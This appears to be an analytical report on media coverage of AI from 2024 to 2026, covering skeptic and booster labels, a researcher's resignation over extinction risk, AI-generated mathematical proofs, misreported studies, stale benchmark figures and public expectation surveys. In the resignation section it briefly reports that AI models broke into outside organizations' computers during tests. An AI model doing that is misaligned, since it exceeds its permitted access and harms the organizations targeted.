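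In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton proposed a different pair of labels in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. One camp believed AI "is fake and sucks", and the other believed it was "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second and thought the first was ignoring mounting evidence.

Several of the people Newton described objected. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom the essay discussed at length, complained that it never seriously engaged with his arguments about the limits of language models (Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*). Newton had conceded that Marcus didn't exactly call AI fake, but added, in a passage that Mind Matters reproduces, that Marcus's arguments were "extremely useful" to people who did. Marcus's arguments could be sound even if people who are wrong find them useful.

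Stiefel, in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, made the more basic objection that the two camps aren't opposites. Many skeptics think AI is dangerous because it works badly. If a chatbot invents a safe dose for a drug, for instance, the harm comes from the patient trusting an unreliable system. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, accepted that AI was real and argued that the hype around it was manufactured.

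These replies are easier to place if how capable AI is and how beneficial it is are separate questions:

| | AI does more good than harm | AI does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is very capable** | It will cure diseases and make most people richer (the usual booster) | It is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe (Newton's "real and dangerous") |
| **AI is much less capable than its makers claim** | It is a handy tool for some jobs and will change little else | It fails often, and people rely on it anyway (the usual skeptic) |

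The line from skeptic to booster runs from the bottom right of this table to the top left. If each person gets one point for thinking AI is very capable and one for thinking it is beneficial, and loses a point for each opposite answer, the booster scores 2 and the skeptic −2. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone scores 0, and so does someone who thinks it is a handy tool for writing emails. Both look like moderates on a single line, although they disagree on both questions.

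Both of the camps Newton labels are in the right-hand column, so his essay's main contrast leaves out everyone who expects AI to do more good than harm. The contrast also obscures Stiefel's point by implying that people who doubt AI's abilities must think it harmless.

Even four groups may be too few. Willison (2024) reports that the educator Benjamin Riley responded to Newton by naming at least nine kinds of skeptic. Willison accepted Riley's description of him as a "technical AI skeptic", someone who enjoys finding out what models can't do. Less than two years later, he was writing about jumps in AI coding ability. A reporter who quoted him only as a skeptic would have given readers a poor idea of what he was likely to think about the next model.

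Progress since 2024 has supported Newton on capability, and anyone who thought AI was a trick that would soon stop improving was wrong. But that progress doesn't justify how he grouped the critics, because many of their complaints were about harm, honesty or who controls the technology, and making models more capable doesn't resolve those.

In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out another position that the usual labels miss. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think people and organizations will adapt more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defense of the status quo, and want institutional reforms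 to make society more resilient.

A reporter might call them boosters for their view of capability and skeptics for their view of its effects. Their position depends on how fast they think a capable technology changes the world outside the laboratory, a question the table above leaves out. Two experts can agree on every test score and still give very different answers to it.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

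On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post received 159 million views. Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon in a reply and gave his estimate of the risk of extinction. Two more AI researchers quit, and *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and Fox News soon covered the warning.

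Newton notes that Hubinger had been posting similar warnings for years. *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) suggests that the press paid attention this time because AI companies had become very rich, their products were everywhere, and a run of headlines had described AI models going rogue. These are reasonable grounds for running a story, but they don't make the extinction forecast more likely to be true.

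Coxon made three kinds of claims, and each needed different evidence:

- **The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.** This is testimony about colleagues, and Coxon was in a good position to give it. Hubinger and several others confirmed that they were worried too. Nobody had surveyed the staff, so it was unclear how many agreed.
- **The companies are acting irresponsibly.** This is partly a value judgment, but reporters could check some of the facts behind it. Both companies' models had recently broken into outside organizations' computers during tests.
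- **AI really could kill everyone by then.** This is a forecast. Experience in pretraining helps a person judge how fast models are improving, but not whether a machine could win a war or spread a disease.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts most of Coxon's testimony but rejects his forecast of human extinction. He complains that the media rarely separate what Coxon knew from what he speculated, and points out that Coxon had not yet explained how extinction would happen.

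Widespread agreement from other researchers strengthened the first claim much more than the third. Anthropic's employees work on the same models and read much of the same research, so ten who fear extinction aren't ten independent pieces of evidence for it. Newton adds that the company's sense of doom attracts recruits, so people who already worried about AI were more likely to be working there when reporters asked.

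Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, took care to explain that Coxon had not called the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate against the pressure to move fast. But the same article paraphrased Hubinger's admission that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to a plan as "not on a path to finding one", removing Hubinger's uncertainty about whether Anthropic would succeed.

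### Three years or four months

How much a reader trusted Coxon probably depended on how a story introduced him. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* judged his views in the headline by calling him a "doomsayer". The journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, described him as a 27-year-old who had worked at Anthropic for "all of four months". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, put his time there at about six weeks, or a few months at most.

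Marcus had already warned on September 10 that false claims about Coxon's career were circulating, possibly because of an inaccurate AI-written profile. Coxon had worked at OpenAI for more than two years before joining Anthropic. Bode's four months may be the right figure for Anthropic alone, but leaving out Coxon's time at OpenAI makes an experienced researcher look like a newcomer.

Bode also misdescribed Coxon's warning in a way that made it easier to dismiss. He wrote that Coxon believed software could soon gain "full human-level awareness" and destroy humanity, and that there was no evidence of this. But Coxon's and Hubinger's widely quoted posts were about what AI might do, not whether it would be aware. A model that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage whether or not it is aware.

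### Whether the coverage was alarmist

Bode makes a stronger case about what the coverage left out. He says words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" were missing, and in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) he objects to *The New York Times* presenting Coxon's resignation as a "rebellion". In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) similarly argues that a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis thought the real story was the philosophy of the executives, whom the press was treating as experts and intellectuals. In *They’re Covering the Wrong AI Story*, Downes (2026) says Jarvis's essay is "not wrong", though he finds it overstated and even crude.

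Critics on the right also thought the press was helping the industry. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, accused the media of campaigning for rules that would favor AI companies. Bonilla, who writes for the conservative Media Research Center, praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. This balance norm suits forecasts of human extinction from AI better than it suited the causes of climate change, because experts disagree widely about extinction. Viewers would still need to know the basis for each guest's estimate.

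These critics chose their own examples. Researchers would have to count stories about data centers, jobs and discrimination before and after September 8 to find out whether the extinction story crowded them out. That coverage might even have risen, because an editor who has just put AI on the front page may want more stories about it.

Other commentators thought the alarm, or at least the anxiety behind it, was warranted. Newton took the warnings seriously but called AI companies "flawed messengers" because people could reasonably suspect them of marketing or seeking favorable rules. He also disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considered anxiety about AI rational but called the public conversation after the resignation "absurd and irresponsible". Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that the coverage left readers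 "uncomfortably short on answers".

The computer scientist Cal Newport fits neither camp. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that AI will improve itself until it reaches superintelligence as one that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. That dismissal looked weaker by November, when forecasters were attributing much of Anthropic's faster progress to AI. But Newport also thinks that the companies' belief in superintelligence makes them reckless, and he wants someone to intervene.

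Separating the forecast from the companies' conduct makes the September argument look quite different:

| Person | Could AI soon kill everyone? | How do AI companies behave? |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Yes, possibly by the end of the decade | Irresponsibly |
| Hubinger | More than a 10% chance within a decade | Anthropic is trying its best, but has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence |
| Newport | No, the technology for it doesn't exist | Recklessly |
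| Marcus | No, not any time soon | With hubris |
| Merchant | No | Dangerously, through surveillance, hacking and automation |
| Bode | There is no evidence for it | Unethically |

These six people aren't a representative sample, and none of them is a booster. But they disagree sharply about extinction, while five condemn the companies' conduct and the sixth admits that his employer has no plan.

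Coxon, a believer in superintelligence, had said that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build it, and Newport, a skeptic, was calling for outside intervention. If a television producer had invited them for a balanced debate, many viewers would have concluded that experts were split on whether to worry about AI companies. An interviewer could have shown where they agreed by asking both whether the companies should be free to continue as they were.

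## How the press handled particular AI results

Most studies of AI news measure tone, but anyone can check the accuracy of a single story by comparing it with the result it reports. Well-known cases help to show how errors arise but not how common they are, because people mostly remember the stories that went wrong. A story may understate what an AI system did, overstate it, or repeat a claim that is no longer true.

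### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations could make a smooth three-dimensional flow "blow up", or reach infinite speed at some point. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that they can, and a version of the proof in Lean. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the proof starts with a smooth fluid at rest and applies a smooth force. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system established the two that amount to a disproof.

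Some headlines stated the result as fact, including Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) and *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Chivers, 2026). Others attributed the claim to OpenAI. The Straits Times ran *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, and BNN Bloomberg ran *OpenAI says AI solved one of math’s hardest problems in days* (2026), from the news agency AFP. The *Science News* headline, *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026), was more doubtful.

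"Says" is a normal way to attribute a company's announcement, and it was fair in the first hours, before outsiders had studied the formal theorem. But reporters would use the same word for a company's boast about its chatbot. The body of a story sometimes gave a very different impression from its headline. Howlett wrote in *Scientific American* that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct, but people who read only the headline, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, saw the result described as a claim.

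The cautious wording became harder to defend over time. On September 21, the University of Chicago mathematician Luis Silvestre said that "the Clay problem is settled". Nine days later, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) understated the evidence by still calling the result a "proposed solution". *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* (Kovac), a *Scientific American* follow-up on engineering uses, also understated it by calling the result a "claimed proof".

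### A dispute over credit

Much of the first day's coverage was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had spent nearly a year on related problems, using both companies' AI tools. On September 7 they announced an AI-assisted proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI started its effort after hearing about the pair's work. Buckmaster said he had asked whether the company's model had been trained on the drafts they had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and got no answer. OpenAI said its researchers and agents hadn't seen the pair's work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster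 said he was making no accusation.

None of these complaints identified an error in the proof. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe the debate as one about credit and the contributions of humans and machines. They also quote Buckmaster calling the episode a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

Yet readers could easily mistake the dispute for doubt about the mathematics. The headline of Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) continued "as Researchers Question Timeline". Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) described the allegations in detail but never mentioned the Lean check, which was why the theorem itself was not in question.

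The norm of balance makes this confusion likely. A reporter covering a company's announcement looks for someone who objects to it, and the most prominent objector here was objecting to something else. Washenko (2026), in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, avoided the confusion in one sentence, saying that AI had solved the problem but that "credit for the accomplishment is murky".

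By late September, the coverage had raised at least four questions, and the evidence for each was in a different state:

| Question | State of the evidence in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a smooth force make a smooth fluid blow up? | Yes, by a computer-checked proof |
| Can a fluid blow up without an outside force? | Open |
| Did Buckmaster and Alpöge's work help OpenAI? | Disputed, with much of the evidence inside OpenAI |
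| Who deserves the credit? | Partly a value judgment |

The better objection to OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof was that it didn't answer the question most experts were asking. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that they wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up by itself. OpenAI's proof relied on an outside force with a contrived formula, using an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Three other mathematicians then proved that the blowup disappears if the force is removed, so OpenAI's method couldn't be extended to the unforced problem. Headlines that called the Millennium Prize problem solved were accurate, because the official statement allows a force, but stories that left out the force overstated how much mathematicians had learned.

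Howlett wrote that the AI's result would never answer the question mathematicians really cared about. That was true of the result, but a reader who took it as a limit on AI would soon have been wrong. On November 20, Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved blowup without a force. They had used AI heavily, and the proof had a version in Lean.

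The mathematician Terence Tao listed that month's results by how well people understood them. The Euler proof was readable, the unforced Navier–Stokes proof needed more work to become readable, and Alpöge's AI-generated proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis existed only as an enormous Lean file. A result can therefore be proved before mathematicians understand the proof, and reporters who ask only whether experts "accept" a proof may get an answer about whether it is correct or about whether it is understood.

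### The four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

Two spaces match continuously if each can be stretched into the other without tearing or gluing. They match smoothly if this can also be done without creating creases or corners. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. One counterexample, called an exotic sphere, is enough to refute it.

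On December 4, 2026, OpenAI posted six papers with two routes to counterexamples to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and a Lean proof that a counterexample exists. Morrison, who helped develop the methods behind one route, points out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that the Lean proof covers the other. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) adds that the papers make broader claims, including that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. So the conjecture is refuted, but a story that presented everything in the six papers as computer-checked would overstate what Lean verified.

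Stories on December 5 differed about whether anyone had checked the proof. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) had a triumphant headline comparing the problem's difficulty to that of the Riemann hypothesis, but its text was more careful. It reported that a third party had compiled the proof and checked which axioms it relied on, and it listed results that the Lean proof left out. GeekRadar also reported that the checker had accepted the central theorem.

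The headline of *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), published the same day, continued "but the Proof Hasn't Been Checked Yet". Faisal mistakenly wrote that nobody had ever run the formal proof, though OpenAI's notes made that easy to assume. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), whose own check was still pending, found that OpenAI had marked the release's review status as "unchecked". But according to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), OpenAI had said only that it didn't run the checks while merging the files into its public collection, so someone may have run them before or after.

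Faisal's error was an understatement that may have begun as stale information. On a story like this, even a few hours can matter.

### Experienced programmers who worked more slowly

Four negative results about AI spread widely in 2025. The most carefully designed study behind them was METR's randomized trial, published in July as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

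Reuters's headline, "AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds", was accurate. METR had warned that its result didn't show that AI fails to speed up most programmers, or that later tools wouldn't help the ones it studied. People misstated the finding when they shortened it to "AI makes programmers slower". The programmers in the study knew their projects unusually well, so they had less to learn from an AI tool than a newcomer might.

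METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. A story that still presents the 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools is therefore out of date. The earlier trial's other lesson, that people can be badly wrong about how much time a tool saves them, is still relevant.

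### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, the Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. *The Guardian* reported a "complete accuracy collapse" on complex problems.

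A sudden collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi may result from small error rates compounding over many moves. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and one illegal move makes the answer wrong. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 88% of seven-disk puzzles (127 moves), 36% of ten-disk puzzles (1,023 moves) and only 2% of twelve-disk puzzles (4,095 moves). It would look as if it had stopped reasoning, although its accuracy on each move hadn't changed. Apple's researchers found that giving models the solution procedure barely helped, which is easier to explain if the models struggled to carry out a long procedure than if they struggled to find one.

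The researchers acknowledged that their puzzles covered a narrow range of reasoning. A month later, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, so part of the finding held up. But some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and on solvable ones, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travelers.

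The paper was sound evidence that the models of early 2025 made mistakes in long, exact procedures. Its title and many of the stories about it encouraged a much broader conclusion, that such models can't really reason. That conclusion went beyond the evidence and understated what AI could do, and the proofs of 2026 have made it very hard to defend.

### The 95% failure rate

In August 2025, *Fortune* reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, citing *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA. They interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

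The report's own figures, given as shares of organizations, don't support the headline:

| Kind of AI tool | Looked into it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully | Successes as a share of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The 5% for custom tools is a share of all organizations, most of which never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about a quarter succeeded, compared with four fifths for general chatbots. *Fortune*'s mistake also appears in the report's summary, which described 5% of pilots as producing large gains.

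The researchers also set a high bar for "success", which for custom tools meant that users or executives had noticed a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit. They called their figures "directionally accurate" because they came from interviews rather than company accounts. They blamed tools that don't learn from their users, a diagnosis in which they had a stake because Project NANDA develops technology for AI agents.

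A Wharton School survey of about 800 American business leaders later in 2025 found that roughly three in four saw positive returns from generative AI. That figure may be too high, because leaders who approved the spending have a reason to report good results. The 95% failure figure understated AI's usefulness even by the report's own numbers, but the true failure rate remains uncertain.

### GPT-5

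The reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 was based more on impressions than on a study. OpenAI had promised something like an expert with a PhD. On the first day, users found mistakes in OpenAI's launch charts and silly errors in the model's answers, and many missed the friendlier model it replaced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a fault in the system that chose between versions had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Within a week, Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker*, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

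Whether GPT-5 looked disappointing depended on the comparison. METR estimated that it could complete half of tasks that take people about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a plausible range from about one hour to four and a half hours. The figure was about an hour and a half for o3, released four months earlier, and about five minutes for the original GPT-4. GPT-5 could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as o3 could, but more than 20 times as long as GPT-4 could. When companies release models more often, each one looks like a smaller step, even if progress is no slower.

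Criticism of the launch was fair, since OpenAI had raised expectations and then shipped a faulty product. But the forecast many people drew from the launch was poor. The first of the jumps in coding ability that Willison described came three months later.

### A checklist for hype

Errors in the other direction often start with a company. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the media researcher Felix Simon says that reporters tend to accept AI developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had cataloged the results in 2022. They examined more than 50 articles from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat for *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, and put the problems into four groups:

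| Group | Pitfalls |
|---|---|
| Flawed comparisons with humans | Attributing agency to AI; pictures of robots; comparisons with human intelligence; comparisons with human skills |
| Exaggerated, false or untestable claims | Hyperbole; comparisons with events such as the industrial revolution; unsupported forecasts; false claims about progress; misreporting a study; grand words for ordinary operations |
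| Uncritical use of interested sources | Treating company staff as neutral; repeating publicity material |
| Neglected limitations | Omitting them; playing them down; casting the people who explain them as skeptics; hiding human labor; giving performance figures without caveats; calling AI an inscrutable black box |

Kapoor and Narayanan found 19 problems in a 2019 *New York Times* feature on Bakpax, a product that used AI to grade schoolwork. Nearly all the article's sources were company spokespeople, and it played down the work teachers did to keep the system running. Bakpax closed in May 2022. The closure doesn't prove the product was bad, but the article had given readers little warning that educational technology often fails.

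They complained that the article lacked "balance" as well as accuracy. Quoting a second source would have helped, because no independent tests had established how well the product worked.

### Two claims that later shrank

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The *ABA Journal*, the magazine of the American Bar Association, reported that the model had aced the exam "with score nearing 90th percentile". *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the comparison seemed to use people who sat the exam in February. Many of them had failed it in July and were retaking it.

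The same score was below the 69th percentile among people who took the exam in July. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and the 48th among those who passed. The score was real and passing was still impressive, but the comparison group was wrong, which very few readers could have spotted. The checklist items that apply here are a comparison with human skills, reliance on a company's own account, and a performance figure without caveats.

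In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, equivalent to "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". The company considered 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. *MIT Technology Review* headlined its story "Google DeepMind's new AI tool helped create more than 700 new materials", but other laboratories had made those materials independently of the tool.

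*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), by the materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri, examined the published list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and also useful. DeepMind stood by its paper, which had predicted stable crystal structures, not finished products. Much of the overstatement therefore came from the word "materials", which readers associate with things people can use. This case fits the pitfalls of hyperbole and repeating a company's terms.

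In both cases, specialists published the correction months after the announcement, when it was no longer front-page news.

Kapoor and Narayanan designed their checklist to catch hype, so it is less useful against unfounded doubt. But two of its items apply to both. One is performance figures given without caveats, such as the 95% failure rate, and the other is misreported studies, such as the one behind "AI makes programmers slower."

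Other items on the checklist need updating. One warns against implying that AI systems may soon act without human supervision, but in 2026 thousands of agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. Another warns against comparisons with human skills, on the grounds that they hide how narrow AI tools are. For today's general models, though, readers often most need a fair comparison with people on the same work.

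### Ten minutes with AI

Universities, like companies, can exaggerate AI results. On October 9, 2026, the University of California, Berkeley, published a press release headlined "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". According to *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* (Cutts, 2026), participants in the study solved fraction problems and reading questions with AI for ten minutes, then lost access to it. They gave up sooner than participants who had never had it, and wrong answers had no consequences for anyone.

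The biologist Carl Bergstrom compared the study to asking people to dig holes, giving some of them shovels and others trowels, and taking the shovels away halfway through. People who lose a shovel may stop because digging now seems a waste of effort, not because they have become less persistent. Testing participants the next day, or taking a calculator away from another group, would help separate these explanations. The study did find an effect, but "erodes your ability" overstates it by implying lasting damage.

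Rachit Dubey, one of the study's authors, said that the press was misrepresenting the work and that the authors had never endorsed such language. Bergstrom replied that authors are responsible when their own university's press office misrepresents them, because they can vet and rewrite what it publishes. Cutts mostly agrees and regards press releases as advertisements that institutions write to attract the media. Scientists have far less control over what a newspaper does with a release.

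### How an accurate figure goes stale

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best AI agent matched professionals on 2.5% of the index's freelance projects. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3%. A story that month that gave 2.5% as the current figure would have understated the best score by a factor of about 16.5.

If the score had grown at a steady rate, it would have doubled about every three months. Real progress probably came in jumps, but the assumption gives a rough idea of what delay does:

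| Age of the 2.5% figure | Best score by then, if growth was steady |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% |
| 6 months | 10% |
| 9 months | 20% |
| 12 months | 40% |

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a researcher cites the 2.5% in a paper, which a journal publishes six months later. A consultant quotes the paper in a report in the summer, and in November a columnist cites "a 2026 report". Each copies the number correctly, but readers now see the date of the latest document instead of the month of the test.

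News habits make such chains more likely. Journalism professor Marisa Porto told Straight Arrow that AI coverage lacks follow-up reporting because the industry rewards whatever is new. A striking first result gets a round of stories, and later scores on the same test get fewer. The early figure has more links and citations than later ones, so the next reporter is more likely to find it.

How much the old figure misleads readers also depends on the claim it is used to support. "AI can do almost no freelance work" was true only in the first month, but "AI fails at most freelance projects" was true in both, since the best system still failed at 58.7% of them in November 2026.

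Even careful reporting can go out of date this way. In June 2026, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) covered new results that seemed to "challenge AI's promise" for solving how fluids swirl. Three months later, Howlett reported OpenAI's proof. Anyone who found the June article through a search in October would have had to notice its date to know that it predated the proof. For test scores, reporters can reduce the problem by putting the test month and model name next to the score, so that anyone who copies the score can copy those too.

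## What the public believes AI can do

Inaccurate news stories don't always leave people with inaccurate beliefs. In August 2026, American adults and employees of Anthropic gave similar answers about what AI could already do. The two groups disagreed much more about what it would be able to do by 2030.

### The expectations gap

*The AI expectations gap*, published for Anthropic by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), makes this comparison. According to a detailed Korean summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online, while 1,334 Anthropic employees from all departments answered an internal poll. Both groups estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies chose to use it. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific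 discovery.

| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% among workers | 75% |
| With AI, a task takes me a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

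The gap between 39% and 91% may exaggerate the disagreement. Respondents gave a date, so someone who thought a discovery by 2030 slightly unlikely counted the same as someone who thought it impossible. Suppose everyone has a probability in mind for a discovery by 2030 and gives a date by then if it is above 50%. If the probabilities in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average of 46% would produce the public's result and an average of 70% would produce the staff's. These averages are 24 points apart, while the two groups' results are 52 points apart.

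The public could also answer "don't know", and 12–21% did, depending on the question. The percentages exclude them. If the Nobel question drew a similar share of "don't know" answers, only 31–34% of all the adults who answered it, including those who didn't know, said AI would be capable of such a discovery by 2030. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

### Agreement about the present

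Americans and Anthropic's staff, who use frontier models every day, gave similar answers about AI's current abilities. This counts against the simple explanation that bad reporting has kept the public ignorant. If most Americans had learned about AI from badly outdated stories, they should have rated its current abilities much lower than the staff did, or much higher if they had mostly believed hype.

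But this doesn't show that the public is well informed. Two groups can produce the same percentages even if many people in one of them are wrong, because those who overestimate AI can cancel out those who underestimate it. Some of the tasks were probably easy to judge, since anyone who has tried a chatbot knows it can write an email. The online panel also left out people who don't use the internet.

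The public also doesn't seem to think AI is a fad. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, roughly twice its usual rate, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the public expected real productivity gains along with some pain for workers.

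In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seem to disagree mainly about how useful AI will become, and much less about what would follow if it became useful.

### Why the staff are a poor standard

A public forecast isn't wrong just because it differs from those of Anthropic's employees. Employees who own shares gain if investors expect AI to become very powerful, and people who already expect this are more likely to apply for a job at the company.

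Their experience is unusual too. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours interactively for every hour worked by employees (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Even the company's non-technical employees each used AI for coding about 90 times a month by May 2026, up from twice a month the previous August (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). Someone who spends the day this way may judge the future of programming well but be wrong about nursing.

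Anthropic staff's reports of time saved aren't reliable measurements either. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Wilmers and colleagues found that individual Anthropic employees produced more as they adopted new tools, so the speedup there is probably real. But they were studying their own company, and extra code isn't always useful.

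Still, the staff may be closer to the truth about 2030. Most forecasters have underestimated AI in recent years, and those who expected the fastest progress were often the least wrong. In September, weeks after the survey, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the result was arguably of that standard, so the public's 39% looks low. Respondents who pictured a new drug or a new particle had better reason to hesitate, because those discoveries take experiments as well as ideas.

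### Testing what people know

In November and December 2025, Anthropic asked 51,993 Americans how well AI could do 14 kinds of work "today". oracore.dev's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, and 44% thought so for service and support.

It is hard to say whether these people were right, because "research" could mean comparing dishwashers or discovering a drug, and AI was much better at the first in 2025. It also depends on whether they were thinking of an average person or an expert.

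To find out whether people overestimate or underestimate AI, researchers need specific questions with known answers. They also need some statements that are true and some that are false. These invented test items would have worked in late November 2026:

| Statement | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | True | Underestimating AI |
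| AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis | True | Underestimating AI |
| The best AI system matches professionals on most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index | False (41.3%) | Overestimating AI |
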